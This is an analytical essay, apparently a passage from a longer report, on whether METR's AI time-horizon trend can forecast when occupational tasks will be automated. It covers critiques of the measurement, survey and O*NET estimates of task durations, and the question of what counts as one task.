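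The researchers suppose that a task contains critical steps, each dependent on the ones before it, and that a model fails once it makes a fatal error. On this theory, the curve is steep if longer tasks contain many more of these steps and flat if they don't. METR attributed many agent failures to trouble with stringing steps together. Writing a single short document for a survey avoids most of that trouble, so both groups may have measured their own tasks correctly.

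Mertens and colleagues suggest instead that the results differ because METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers, while their own allow many acceptable ones. This may well be part of the reason, but the problem with the format remains. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give agents long office tasks to carry out in full and have experienced workers judge the results.

Other doubts concern the raters. The blog post *Rising Tides*, a critique of the first version, suggests that they may have grown tired or judged long tasks more generously. It also argues that Prolific users probably guessed they were grading AI and may have adjusted their standards. On the steep curve in the earlier table, 34 percent of answers to ten-hour tasks would be good enough, compared with 53 percent on the flat one. For generosity to explain the whole difference, raters would have to pass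 about three in ten of the bad answers to ten-hour tasks while judging the one-hour tasks correctly. That seems too much for tiredness alone, although a rater reading five plans for a week-long project can't easily check whether any of them would work.

The durations are also doubtful because each is a single rater's estimate. *Rising Tides* questions the times given for two of the published examples, including the week for the training programme. Random errors in the durations make any curve look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope of 1.08 and added noise to the durations until the slope shrank to 0.27. For that to happen, the typical estimate had to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. They also found almost the same slope when they used only durations that raters gave before seeing any answers. These are good replies to the objection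 about random error, but they don't address systematic error, such as raters giving the time for the whole activity when the model only had to write an outline of it.

METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, which nearly every recent model completes. The researchers also considered whether METR's curve is steep only because of these tasks. Removing the shortest tasks lowered METR's slope from 1.08 to 0.99, so they explain very little of the gap.

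The choice of tasks probably raises the success rates more than it flattens the curve. GPT-4 removed tasks where a language model would be of little use, and GPT-5 removed scenarios that needed anything besides text. *Rising Tides* objects that the screening prompt told GPT-4 to count technology expected within the next 12 to 24 months, which could have lowered the success rates by letting in tasks that the models of the time couldn't do. Mertens and colleagues themselves worry that the success rates may be too high, because occupations whose workers are hard to recruit may also be harder to automate.

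The result is therefore strong evidence about work in which a person supplies the facts and wants a short document back, but much weaker evidence about projects that take a worker days. For short documents, a task's length is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it, and a forecast based on horizons would give false precision. Even for this work, Mertens warned in his interview with Murray that the success rates are not the share of tasks that firms could automate today. The models in the survey had every fact they needed, but in a real workplace those facts may be incomplete, hard to gather or restricted by regulation.

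## The view that jobs differ too much from test tasks

Mertens's warning about incomplete facts at work is close to the main argument of the sceptics, who doubt that tests made of self-contained tasks can show when AI will be able to do a job. They make two claims that people often confuse. The first is that METR's time horizon is a bad measurement, mainly because the human completion times it is based on are wrong. The second is that the horizon measures test tasks well enough but has little bearing on jobs. More careful timing would answer only the first claim.

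### Why AI had not taken over ten-minute work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, accepts METR's exponential trend for software but doubts that it applies to jobs. *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, which Epoch published when the longest AI time horizon was about an hour, points out that most emails take less time than that to write. A simple reading of METR's chart would therefore suggest that AI could already handle them, yet billions of people were still writing their own. Some of them may just have underused AI, but the evidence for that was weak. In a 2025 survey by Lockey and colleagues, which Epoch cites, 58 percent of people who never intentionally used AI at work said that AI tools were not helpful, required or used for their work, and only 14 percent said that they didn't understand how to use them.

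Epoch AI's most fully illustrated explanation is that AIs lack context. Its examples are emails that the essay's author had received. To answer one about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether the author wanted the job and when they were free. Another followed up on an earlier conversation about a project, and the AI had not heard that conversation. A third asked for advice about Epoch's kind of research, and a good answer depended on knowing what it is like to work there. The fourth asked for feedback on a specialist topic, and it was the only one where the main obstacle was a lack of expertise. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but supplying the rest of the context might require people to record their conversations routinely, which would create privacy and security problems.

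This objection is hard for defenders of the timetable view to answer because they treat each obstacle as a fixed delay, which works only if better models steadily overcome the obstacle. A model that doesn't know what two colleagues agreed at lunch has the same problem whether its time horizon is one hour or forty. A more capable agent could search old messages or ask someone, so part of the gap between test tasks and jobs probably closes as models improve. But asking a busy colleague a few questions can take up most of the time saved by automating a ten-minute task.

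Missing context also makes work hard to divide. Todd and Fox expect people to split long projects into pieces that AI can manage. Epoch AI replies that if splitting always worked, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy. In practice, each piece depends on decisions made in the others, and when a project fails, it is hard to tell which piece caused the failure.

Requiring higher reliability also shortens the horizon. Epoch AI calculated that raising the required success rate from 50% to 99%, which makes the odds of success about a hundred times as high, cut the hour-long horizon to less than a minute. That standard may be stricter than the one people meet, since METR's baseliners completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, although many of them lacked the right expertise or got bored. Epoch concedes that nobody knows what success rate most work requires,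 and that this weakens the argument.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to the fact that the tests cover a narrow range of tasks. By some measures, only about 35 percent of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software is a small part of those. A similar method applied to chess would have given AI horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. AI also struggled with some very short computer tasks. On OSWorld, where simple tasks took people a median of 112 seconds, the best systems succeeded a little over 40 percent of the time, and people about 73 percent. The OSWorld result may support the timetable view better than the sceptics' view, because Epoch expected AI to pass 85 percent by the end of the year.

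### Work that nobody has specified

Much valuable work, such as deciding what to do and keeping colleagues coordinated for weeks, has no defined task that can be timed. Todd accepts this but still expects the trend to reach such work, partly because models can take in more and more text at once. Taking in more text helps only with context that somebody has written down. Todd also says that if progress stalled on long, vague work, people would have extremely smart assistants but nothing close to an autonomous worker.

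The timetable view depends on the gap between tidy and untidy work staying roughly constant. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. METR's November 2026 update gives similar evidence. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a wide gap in 2026 but not whether it is growing, though Naam's data on OpenAI's internal work suggest that it is.

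Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI, will limit how fast society is transformed. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they ask which of these bottlenecks institutions could remove. Their argument concerns adoption, so it doesn't change the date when AI becomes able to do a task, but a forecast that gets that date right could still be years too early about when the job is automated.

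### Why METR does not equate an eight-hour horizon with a job

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs: it measures how long tasks take newcomers, its tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. A forecaster can allow for the first two by starting from a shorter horizon. It is harder to allow for work that no program can score, such as writing good documentation. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that AI may be worse at such work because reinforcement learning often relies on automatic scoring, so companies can most easily train models on the kind of task used in the tests. METR did find that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it by program.

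One of the original study's main authors argued in a January 2026 note that most months-long projects require collaboration, which METR's suite left out. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that AI can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none, and the data can't show which. Yet Todd expects the large economic effects to come from projects that take weeks or months. The author also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

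### Whether the horizon is measured wrongly

In Transformer, Nathan Witkin makes both claims and argues that METR's graph gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR did not comment for his article, but the January note covers many of the same points, and outside analysts have tested others.

Witkin's objection to unrealistic tasks is part of the argument that jobs differ too much from test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors, and Witkin says no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. He thinks this should have been the headline result. METR explains that test designers have to trade realism off against variety and cost. Todd reasons that a low starting level only delays automation.

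Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and that the tasks themselves were public in another ten. A model that has memorised solutions would appear more capable than it is. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on a few unpublished problems from METR's own code, and the agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. This is reassuring, but the sample was very small.

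Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long people took to complete the tasks. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per HCAST task, mostly from people it found through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest, so the average person had a reason to work slowly. METR's own engineers, who knew its code, fixed problems in it 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did.

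METR accepts that its human times are probably too long for an expert with the usual context. The small number of attempts matters less than Witkin supposes. He expected honest confidence intervals for the human times to be enormous, but when ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals for AI horizons widened by only 14 percent. However, that calculation covers only differences among METR's contractors, so it doesn't measure how they differ from other engineers.

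Some errors are also in the opposite direction, because leaving out failed attempts makes difficult tasks look too short. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* adds that METR mostly stopped people at eight hours, and questions the estimates METR used when nobody finished a task. One of these estimates relied mainly on the hours a playtester reported, and both the playtester and the contributor earned more if that number was higher.

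Defenders often reply that errors in the task times would shift the whole graph without changing its slope. Witkin answers that experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true doubling time longer. METR responds in a note that its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length can't change the slope much. The note also includes a caution from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

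Suppose METR's times are right for 15-second tasks, but the error grows steadily with task length until 40-hour tasks are listed at ten times their true length. A reported horizon of 40 hours would then actually be four hours, and a reported doubling time of 3.6 months would actually be 4.8 months. The wait for a task that takes an expert 160 hours would rise from seven months to just over two years. That would be a serious error, but the corrected forecast would still give a date, around the start of 2029.

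In the comments on his Transformer article, Witkin argues that the graph is so noisy that it should not change anyone's views at all. He also dismisses METR's similar trends in other fields, because many of the human times there are guesses and AI companies train their models for the same benchmarks. His point about the other fields is fair, but his conclusion about the graph is too strong. An 18-fold error is about four doublings, while the rise from GPT-2's two seconds to a working week is about 16. The close relation that Fithian found between human times and difficulty for AI would also be very unlikely if the times were mostly noise. Missing context and unspecified work are therefore much stronger objections to using horizons to forecast jobs than errors in the human times.

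### What each view predicts

METR could test Witkin's criticism of the timings by having experts in each subject repeat the tasks for a fixed fee. If the criticism is right, times on the long tasks would fall more than times on the short ones. The three views of automation disagree about what happens to real work as horizons grow. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be ten times as long in November 2027 as it was a year earlier. The table shows what each view implies for that year.

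| View | What it predicts for the year | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task length gives a timetable | The horizon for real office work also grows about tenfold, however short it is now | Horizons for real work grow much more slowly than METR's |
| Success rises at every length | A text task that AI completes 80% of the time rises to about 86%, whether it takes half an hour or a week | Agents that carry out whole office projects master the short ones well before the long ones |
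| Jobs differ too much from tests | People keep doing ten-minute tasks that depend on unwritten context, unless employers supply that context or reorganise the work | Better models take over those tasks with no more information than they have now |

All three predictions could come true, each in a different kind of work. Agents might take on much longer software projects while short written answers improve by a few points and people keep writing their own emails.

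## How long occupational tasks take

Forecasters need a task's instance duration to estimate when it can be automated, but no official source provides this. Researchers have instead estimated durations by asking workers or language models, or by working backwards from the length of the working day. For some kinds of work, these estimates differ by a factor of eight or more, equivalent to at least three doublings of the time horizon.

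### What official statistics record

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which the Census Bureau conducts, is the obvious source of data on how long tasks take. Interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people during 2025. Each person went through a single day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and said how long each activity lasted. If someone did two things at once, the interviewer recorded only the main one.

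The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) gives nearly everything people do at work the same code. The bureau's *ATUS 2025 Lexicon* (2025) lists checking e-mail, marking assignments, writing memos and calling clients as examples of "Work, main job". Its *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025) tell interviewers not to collect individual activities during a student's school day, and compare this to how they treat a working day. The main exceptions are social activities, such as golf with a client, which has its own code. The survey can therefore separate a sales manager's golf from the rest of her job, but not her contract negotiations from her expense claims.

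The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey gives a reliable total for time spent working. In 2025, on the days they worked, full-time workers averaged 8.1 hours and all employed people averaged 7.66 hours. Any estimate of how long an occupation's tasks take has to fit into roughly that many hours a day.

O*NET's frequency ratings are closer to what a forecaster needs. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) converts them into the number of times a day workers do each task, for 876 occupations. "Hourly or more" counts as seven times a day, "several times daily" as two, and "daily" as one. The four rarer categories, from "more than weekly" to "yearly or less", become fractions that depend on the hours and weeks people in the occupation usually work. Workers for whom the task isn't relevant count as zero.

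The researchers then averaged over everyone who answered. If 20 percent of workers do a task hourly, 40 percent do it several times a day and 40 percent do it daily, the expected frequency is

0.2 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 instances a day

Some of the results look sensible. For example, dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth about six times a day and run a community health clinic about once every thousand days. Others are hard to interpret, such as the result that airline pilots monitor their instruments 5.26 times a day on this measure, although they do it continuously.

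The conversion also counts at most seven instances of a task per day. Suppose a customer service representative takes 60 five-minute calls a day, which fill five hours. A researcher who divides those five hours by seven calls would estimate 43 minutes per call, more than eight times the actual length, although the share of time spent on calls would still be right.

How often workers do a task is a poor guide to how much of their time it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked each occupation's tasks by frequency and by their final estimates of time share, and the two rankings were significantly correlated in only 131 of the 876 occupations. In those 131, the correlation was negative on average, so more frequent tasks tended to take up less of the day.

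### Asking workers

The most direct way to find out how long a task takes is to ask someone who does it. Mertens and colleagues did this in a survey, and the median estimate was 2 hours 45 minutes.

The mean task length was 10.6 hours, almost four times the median, because a minority of very long tasks pulled it up. A forecaster who used the mean for a typical task would overestimate its length by nearly two doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the predicted automation date would be seven months too late.

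The same problem affects comparisons between occupations. Mean durations run from 1.3 hours in healthcare support to 21.3 hours in architecture and engineering, a sixteenfold range. A few long tasks can raise a mean well above the length of a typical task, so this range doesn't show that AI will reach the typical engineering task four doublings after the typical healthcare support task. For example, four 20-hour tasks have a mean of 20 hours, and so do three 3-hour tasks and one 71-hour task, but most tasks in the second group come within reach almost three doublings earlier.

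A geometric mean would suit the forecasting formula better. The wait for each task depends on the logarithm of its duration, so the average wait over many tasks is

average wait = τ × log₂(G / H₀)

where G is the geometric mean of the durations. (A task that is already within reach counts as a negative wait.) Suppose three tasks take 1, 10 and 100 hours and the horizon is one hour. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the waits are 0, 12 and 24 months, and their average is 12 months. That is exactly the wait for a 10-hour task, and 10 hours is the geometric mean. The ordinary mean is 37 hours and gives almost 19 months.

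More than 90% of the durations in the survey are below 40 hours, the best 50% horizon reported for November 2026. Taken literally, the formula therefore gives no wait for most of this work. Duration still affects the date if the work needs a higher success rate. For example, if the 80% horizon is about eight hours, a 25-hour task is 1.6 doublings away, or six months at the faster pace.

The survey included only written work, so these durations describe only part of each job. For example, the mean of 12.1 hours for construction and extraction covers planning and paperwork but not the building work. GPT-5 also set the size of each scenario, and even a realistic scenario can take more or less time than the task usually does.

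### Asking a language model

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, estimates the length of tasks that people had already brought to a language model. Claude read 100,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service and estimated how many hours a competent professional would need to do the work in each one without AI, given the necessary skills, background information and tools. The researchers matched the conversations to O*NET tasks and took the median estimate for each task. The average across conversations was 1.4 hours.

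The table compares these estimates with the workers' estimates for similar groups of occupations.

| Occupations | Claude's estimates from conversations, mean hours | Workers' estimates in the survey, mean hours |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 2.0 | 16.8 |
| Legal | 1.8 | 10.1 |
| Education | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Arts and media | 1.6 | 14.1 |
| Food preparation | about 0.5 | 2.4 |

Taking a median for each task removes the most extreme conversations, which explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably arises because people ask a chatbot for only part of a task. A manager planning a reorganisation may ask for a draft of one announcement, and that conversation then represents the whole planning task. Conversations also leave out physical work, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, and one conversation can cover several O*NET tasks. The 1.4 hours is therefore a fair estimate of the size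 of the requests people made in 2025, but it probably understates how long the underlying tasks take.

Anthropic tested the estimates in two ways, first by rewording the question to see whether Claude's answers stayed consistent. The answers were similar, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the estimates are stable, but they could be consistently wrong.

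The second test is more informative because it used recorded working time. The researchers took 1,000 software tasks from the issue trackers of open-source projects, where developers had estimated each task in advance and then logged the hours it took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its estimates from only the title and description. They had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the logged hours, compared with 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean every task was in the right order.) On a logarithmic scale, which also reflects how far apart the durations are, the developers did clearly better, with a correlation of 0.67 against Claude's 0.46. Giving Claude ten worked examples hardly changed this.

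Claude also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. These errors push forecast dates closer together. Suppose two tasks really take 15 minutes and 30 hours, but Claude estimates 30 minutes and 15 hours. The gap between them shrinks from 6.9 doublings to 4.9, so the forecast is one doubling too late for the short task and one doubling too early for the long task.

Anthropic has since made these estimates a regular measurement. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues includes the time a person would need without AI among the basic measures that the company calls economic primitives. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports a sample of one million chat conversations and one million transcripts from Anthropic's API, all from November 2025. Repeated measurements can show whether people are giving Claude longer tasks,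 but the results still depend on which tasks people choose to give it.

Anthropic used a separate question to estimate how workers divide their time among tasks. It gave Claude the full list of tasks for an occupation, asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each, and scaled the answers to fit one working week. By these estimates, programmers spend 23 percent of their time writing and maintaining code and 15 percent analysing and rewriting programs. Nobody has checked these shares against recorded time.

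### Fitting the tasks into a seven-hour day

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also began by asking a language model how long tasks take. When they multiplied the answers by O*NET's task frequencies, the tasks added up to more hours than people work. So they instead asked the model only which of two tasks takes longer, and used the length of the working day to determine the hours.

GPT-5.2 compared every pair of tasks within each occupation. Its instructions were to ignore how often people do the tasks, leave out idle waiting, and assume a typical worker without generative AI. For example, one haircut takes a barber longer than answering one phone call. The researchers discarded pairs that the model judged equal or undecidable, and answers to which it gave a probability below 70 percent. They ranked the tasks from the remaining comparisons with Copeland's method, which orders tasks by how many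 comparisons they win. The comparisons for all 876 occupations cost $250, so it would be cheap to repeat them when the underlying data change. O*NET's 31.0 release updated the task ratings for 205 occupations.

The next step is a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear conditions. One condition is that the tasks fill the day:

sum over all tasks of (instance duration × instances per day) = 7 hours

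Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose seven hours instead of eight to leave time for breaks and for work that O*NET doesn't list. The durations also can't be negative, and each task must take longer than the next one in the ranking by at least a fixed margin, ε. Many sets of durations can meet these conditions, so the program picks the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest tasks. The researchers justify this choice by assuming that most occupations contain tasks of very different lengths.

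An invented job with three tasks shows what the program does. A worker writes a report every other day, holds two meetings a day and answers seven enquiries a day. The model ranks the report as longest and the enquiry as shortest. If r, m and e are the three durations in hours, the day is full when

0.5r + 2m + 7e = 7

Suppose the margin ε is six minutes. The table gives two solutions that satisfy every condition.

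| Task | Instances per day | Duration with the largest difference | Duration with equal time shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.5 | 13 hours 36 minutes | 4 hours 40 minutes |
| Meeting | 2 | 6 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Enquiry | 7 | 0 minutes | 20 minutes |

The order and the frequencies are the same in both columns, but the report takes almost three times as long in the first. That difference is 1.5 doublings of the time horizon, which would take between five and eleven months depending on the doubling time. The first solution also can't be right, because it implies that answering an enquiry takes no time.

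A wider margin leaves fewer solutions. If each task has to be at least two hours longer than the next, the report must take between 4.1 and 6 hours. If the margin exceeds 2 hours 20 minutes, the program has no solution because the tasks no longer fit into the day.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues often ran into this last problem with the real data. They dropped ranking conditions, starting with the task at the bottom, until a solution existed. They had to do this for at least one task in 64 percent of occupations.

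They also searched for other solutions that met the same conditions. They treated each solution as a list of hours per day for each task and found that the most distant alternative was 1.5 hours away on average and about six hours away in the worst case. The researchers take the small average as evidence that the conditions largely determine the solution. But in the three-task job, the range narrows because of the margin, which the researchers chose themselves. A narrow range of solutions therefore doesn't show that the hours are right.

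Another weakness is that the method multiplies a task's average frequency by its average duration, which can misstate the average time workers spend on it. Suppose one worker does a task twice a day at two hours each time, and a faster colleague does it four times a day at one hour each time. Both spend four hours a day on it, but multiplying the average frequency (3) by the average duration (1.5 hours) gives 4.5 hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that correcting it would require data linking each worker's speed to how often they do the task.

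### What the workers' rankings confirm

To test the linear program's ordering of tasks by duration, the researchers recruited full-time workers in five occupations. The workers learned what counts as a single instance of a task, compared pairs of tasks from their own occupation, and could correct the resulting ranking. Of 86 recruits, 52 passed the checks for attention and consistency. The researchers then compared the workers' combined ranking with the linear program's.

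They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.50 means the rankings agree on three pairs in four.

| Occupation | Workers | Tau between the method and the workers' combined ranking | Average tau between one worker and the combined ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
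| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 11 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 11 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The method agrees with the group about as well as a typical member does, which is a good result for a language model that was given only one-line task descriptions. However, the figure for customer service representatives narrowly misses statistical significance, and the sample covers only five of 876 occupations, all of them office jobs.

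Tau depends only on order, so the test doesn't check the hours. In the three-task job, both columns of durations would get the same score, although one puts the report at 13.6 hours and the other at 4.7. Nobody asked the workers to estimate hours. They compared tasks only within their own occupation, so their answers can't show whether a lawyer's longest task takes more or less time than a developer's.

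Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their durations with Anthropic's and found a rank correlation of 0.54. This is weaker support than it seems, since they had chosen the 70 percent cut-off partly because it gave the closest match to Anthropic's figures. Both sets of estimates also come from language models, which may make similar mistakes.

The hours are least certain for rare tasks, which include many of the longest projects. A 40-hour task done once in a 260-day working year averages nine minutes a day, and a 160-hour task averages 37 minutes. The seven-hour total is little help in telling which length is right, but the difference moves a forecast by two doublings of the AI time horizon. If the report in the three-task job were a yearly task, the program would estimate its length at about 1,770 hours.

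### How much of a job, and when

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed the method to estimate time shares, which are less affected by errors in individual durations. They applied these shares to a common measure of exposure to AI, which counts a task as highly exposed if a language model could save more than half the time it takes. A widely cited 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues calculated an occupation's exposure by counting its tasks, with O*NET's supplemental tasks at half weight. Weighting tasks by time instead changes some of the results considerably.

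| Occupation | Exposed share, counting tasks | Exposed share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Training and development managers | 35% | 89% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |

A massage therapist's exposed tasks are writing treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists, none of which takes long compared with giving massages. An actuary has many tasks that involve other people, such as negotiating terms and testifying before public agencies, but spends most of the day doing statistical analysis and calculating premiums. Eleven of the 25 most exposed occupations drop out of the list when exposure is measured by time instead of number of tasks, and nine of those eleven are clerical or customer service jobs.

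Time weights lower exposure for most occupations and raise it for the most exposed ones. This pattern seems fairly reliable, since it held when the researchers replaced the largest-difference rule with one that spreads time as evenly as the conditions allow. Figures for individual occupations are less certain. For example, the 89 percent figure for actuaries depends on the hours that the program assigns to a few long analytical tasks, and no actuary has checked those hours.

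These shares measure how much of a job AI could affect, but not when. The timing depends on instance duration, which can differ greatly between tasks with the same time share. Suppose a worker spends a quarter of an 1,800-hour working year on five-minute enquiries and another quarter on a single 450-hour project. A 40-hour horizon is far longer than an enquiry, but it would have to double about 3.5 times to match the project. That would take a little over a year if horizons double every 3.6 months and about two years if they double every seven months.

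A forecast for a whole job needs both quantities:

share of the job within reach at time t = sum of the time shares of all tasks with D ≤ H(t)

If the same worker spends the other half of the year on 20-hour analyses, 75 percent of the job is within reach at a 40-hour horizon, judging by task length alone. The remaining 25 percent comes within reach all at once, when the horizon passes 450 hours. An error in the time shares would change the 75 percent figure, and an error in the project's duration would change the date when the rest comes within reach.

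The existing data are therefore better suited to the first half of the calculation than to the second. Only Anthropic has compared its estimates with logged hours, and only for software. Records of when workers start and finish particular tasks would help most with long, rare projects, where the estimates are weakest and automation is forecast to come latest.

Even with good records, someone would have to decide where one instance of a task ends. GPT-5.2's instructions defined one instance of a task that takes many sessions, such as writing a book, as one day's meaningful progress. Under that definition, writing a novel counts as a task of a few hours, which a 2026 time horizon already covers.

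## How much work counts as one task

Many O*NET statements leave open how much work counts as one instance, as is also true of a novel. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) uses the example of a statement for tax preparers that begins "prepare or assist in preparing simple to complex tax returns" and covers clients who are individuals or small businesses. The table gives four readings of that statement, with invented but plausible durations. The dates assume the 40-hour horizon that Faisal reports for 20 November 2026, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months before and after that date.

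| What counts as one task | Working time | When the 50% horizon reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Entering one client's figures | 15 minutes | September 2024 |
| One small-business return | 8 hours | March 2026 |
| Five years of unfiled returns for one business, with the books rebuilt from bank statements | 160 hours | June 2027 |
| A filing season of 200 small-business returns | 1,600 hours | June 2028 |

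The dates span almost four years, and would span more than seven years if the time horizon doubled every seven months. Errors in measuring how long people take matter much less than the choice of what counts as one task. The five-year job is 20 times as long as a single return, whereas ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3 for a large timing error.

### METR's rule

METR requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. One way to apply the rule is to ask whether many people could do the parts at the same time without talking to each other. They could with the thousand one-hour mathematics problems, so those don't count as one task. Neither does a search for a few facts in ten million words of text, because each person could search a different portion. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where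 each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

How much work counts as one task matters because repetition adds hours without making the work harder. An AI system that succeeds on half of individual tax returns would produce about 100 good ones in a season of 200. Those returns are useful even if the others fail, whereas a half-finished debugging job may be worth nothing.

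By this rule, the filing season is an eight-hour task done 200 times. A forecaster who enters it as a single 1,600-hour task predicts automation more than two years too late. The five years of unfiled returns mostly do count as one task, because each year's opening balances are the previous year's closing balances, and a mistake in the first year carries through to the last.

Even that job can be partly divided. Suppose sorting the bank transactions takes 20 hours for each year, and the remaining 60 hours of work depend on the results. Five people could each sort one year at the same time, so the longest chain of dependent work is 80 hours, half the total. Using 80 hours instead of 160 makes the forecast one doubling time earlier. METR's word "trivially" is compatible with either figure, but the longest chain seems closer to the purpose of the rule.

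### Statements without a clear unit

O*NET statements fit METR's rule best when they describe work with a recognisable product, such as a tax return or a treatment plan. Many others cover a series of short jobs, such as a customer service representative's calls, and the right duration is then the length of one call. Frequency ratings help identify these statements, since a task that workers do hourly can't usually take a week each time.

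A standing responsibility is harder to time because it has no end. An airline pilot monitors the instruments for the whole flight, and one instance of this task could be a glance of a few seconds, a flight of several hours or a career. If each reading made sense on its own, monitoring would resemble the search through ten million words, and the glance would be the right unit. But a slow fuel leak may show up only when the pilot compares readings over an hour. The relevant length is then the period over which she has to connect the readings, which the task statement doesn't specify.

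Other task statements cover work of very different sizes. "Simple to complex" tax returns might take from an hour to several weeks, and writing and maintaining code includes both one-line fixes and new systems. Because a single duration hides this variation, it would be better to estimate what share of instances falls into each range of durations and forecast each range separately.

### Splitting tasks into ordered steps

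Many O*NET task statements combine different kinds of work, so Dominski and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks, about five per task. The model listed the steps a worker takes from start to finish, gave each step a share of the task's time, and labelled it as one of seven kinds of activity, such as gathering information or physical work. Where a statement was ambiguous, the model used the most common interpretation for that occupation.

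Three language models then judged, among other things, whether AI could complete each subtask to a professional standard without a person. The score for a task is the share of its time taken up by subtasks that AI could complete:

completion share = sum over subtasks of (time share × 1 if AI could complete it, 0 if not)

The next table uses the steps that Dominski and colleagues list for a tax return. The time shares and the answers are invented, and the working times assume the return takes eight hours.

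| Subtask | Time share | Working time | Could AI complete it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review the client's documents | 25% | 2 hours | Yes |
| Compute taxable income | 20% | 1 hour 36 minutes | Yes |
| Enter the data | 20% | 1 hour 36 minutes | Yes |
| Review the return | 15% | 1 hour 12 minutes | Yes |
| Communicate with the client | 15% | 1 hour 12 minutes | No |
| Authorise the return for submission | 5% | 24 minutes | No |

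The completion share is 80 percent, but AI can't complete the return without a person. Splitting the work also changes the forecast, even though the AI's abilities are the same. The longest step takes two hours, so AI can do every step at least two doublings of the time horizon, or seven months at the faster pace, before it can do the whole return.

Dominski and colleagues also had whole tasks rated, to check how much the splitting mattered. These ratings ranked the tasks similarly, but the scores were lower and coarser. A likely reason for the difference is that a rater who sees one impossible subtask may mark down the whole task, while separate ratings give credit for the rest. The subtask scores also tracked workers' reported use of AI slightly better. This is only weak evidence that subtasks are the right unit for forecasting automation, because someone who uses AI for a single subtask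 already counts as a user.

The subtasks have no standard length. Dominski and colleagues asked for three to seven per task, whatever its size, so a five-minute phone call is split into subtasks of about a minute and a 160-hour project into subtasks of about 32 hours. To compare the subtasks with a time horizon, a forecaster would still need to know how long the whole task takes.

### The work of joining the steps

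Rating each step of a task separately leaves out the work of making the steps fit together. An economics teacher might get a good syllabus, good lectures and a good exam from AI, then find that the exam covers a model the lectures skipped. She also has to change later lectures when students misunderstand earlier ones. Some forecasters use the term "sequential coherence" for the ability to keep a long series of steps consistent. Like METR, they see it as a bigger obstacle for AI than any single step, and they use a task's length as a rough measure of how much coherence it requires. The measure is rough because some tasks, such as reading a 400-page contract, take long only because each step is slow.

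The simplest model of such a task has n steps. Each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the result. The chance of completing the whole task is then

P = pⁿ

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

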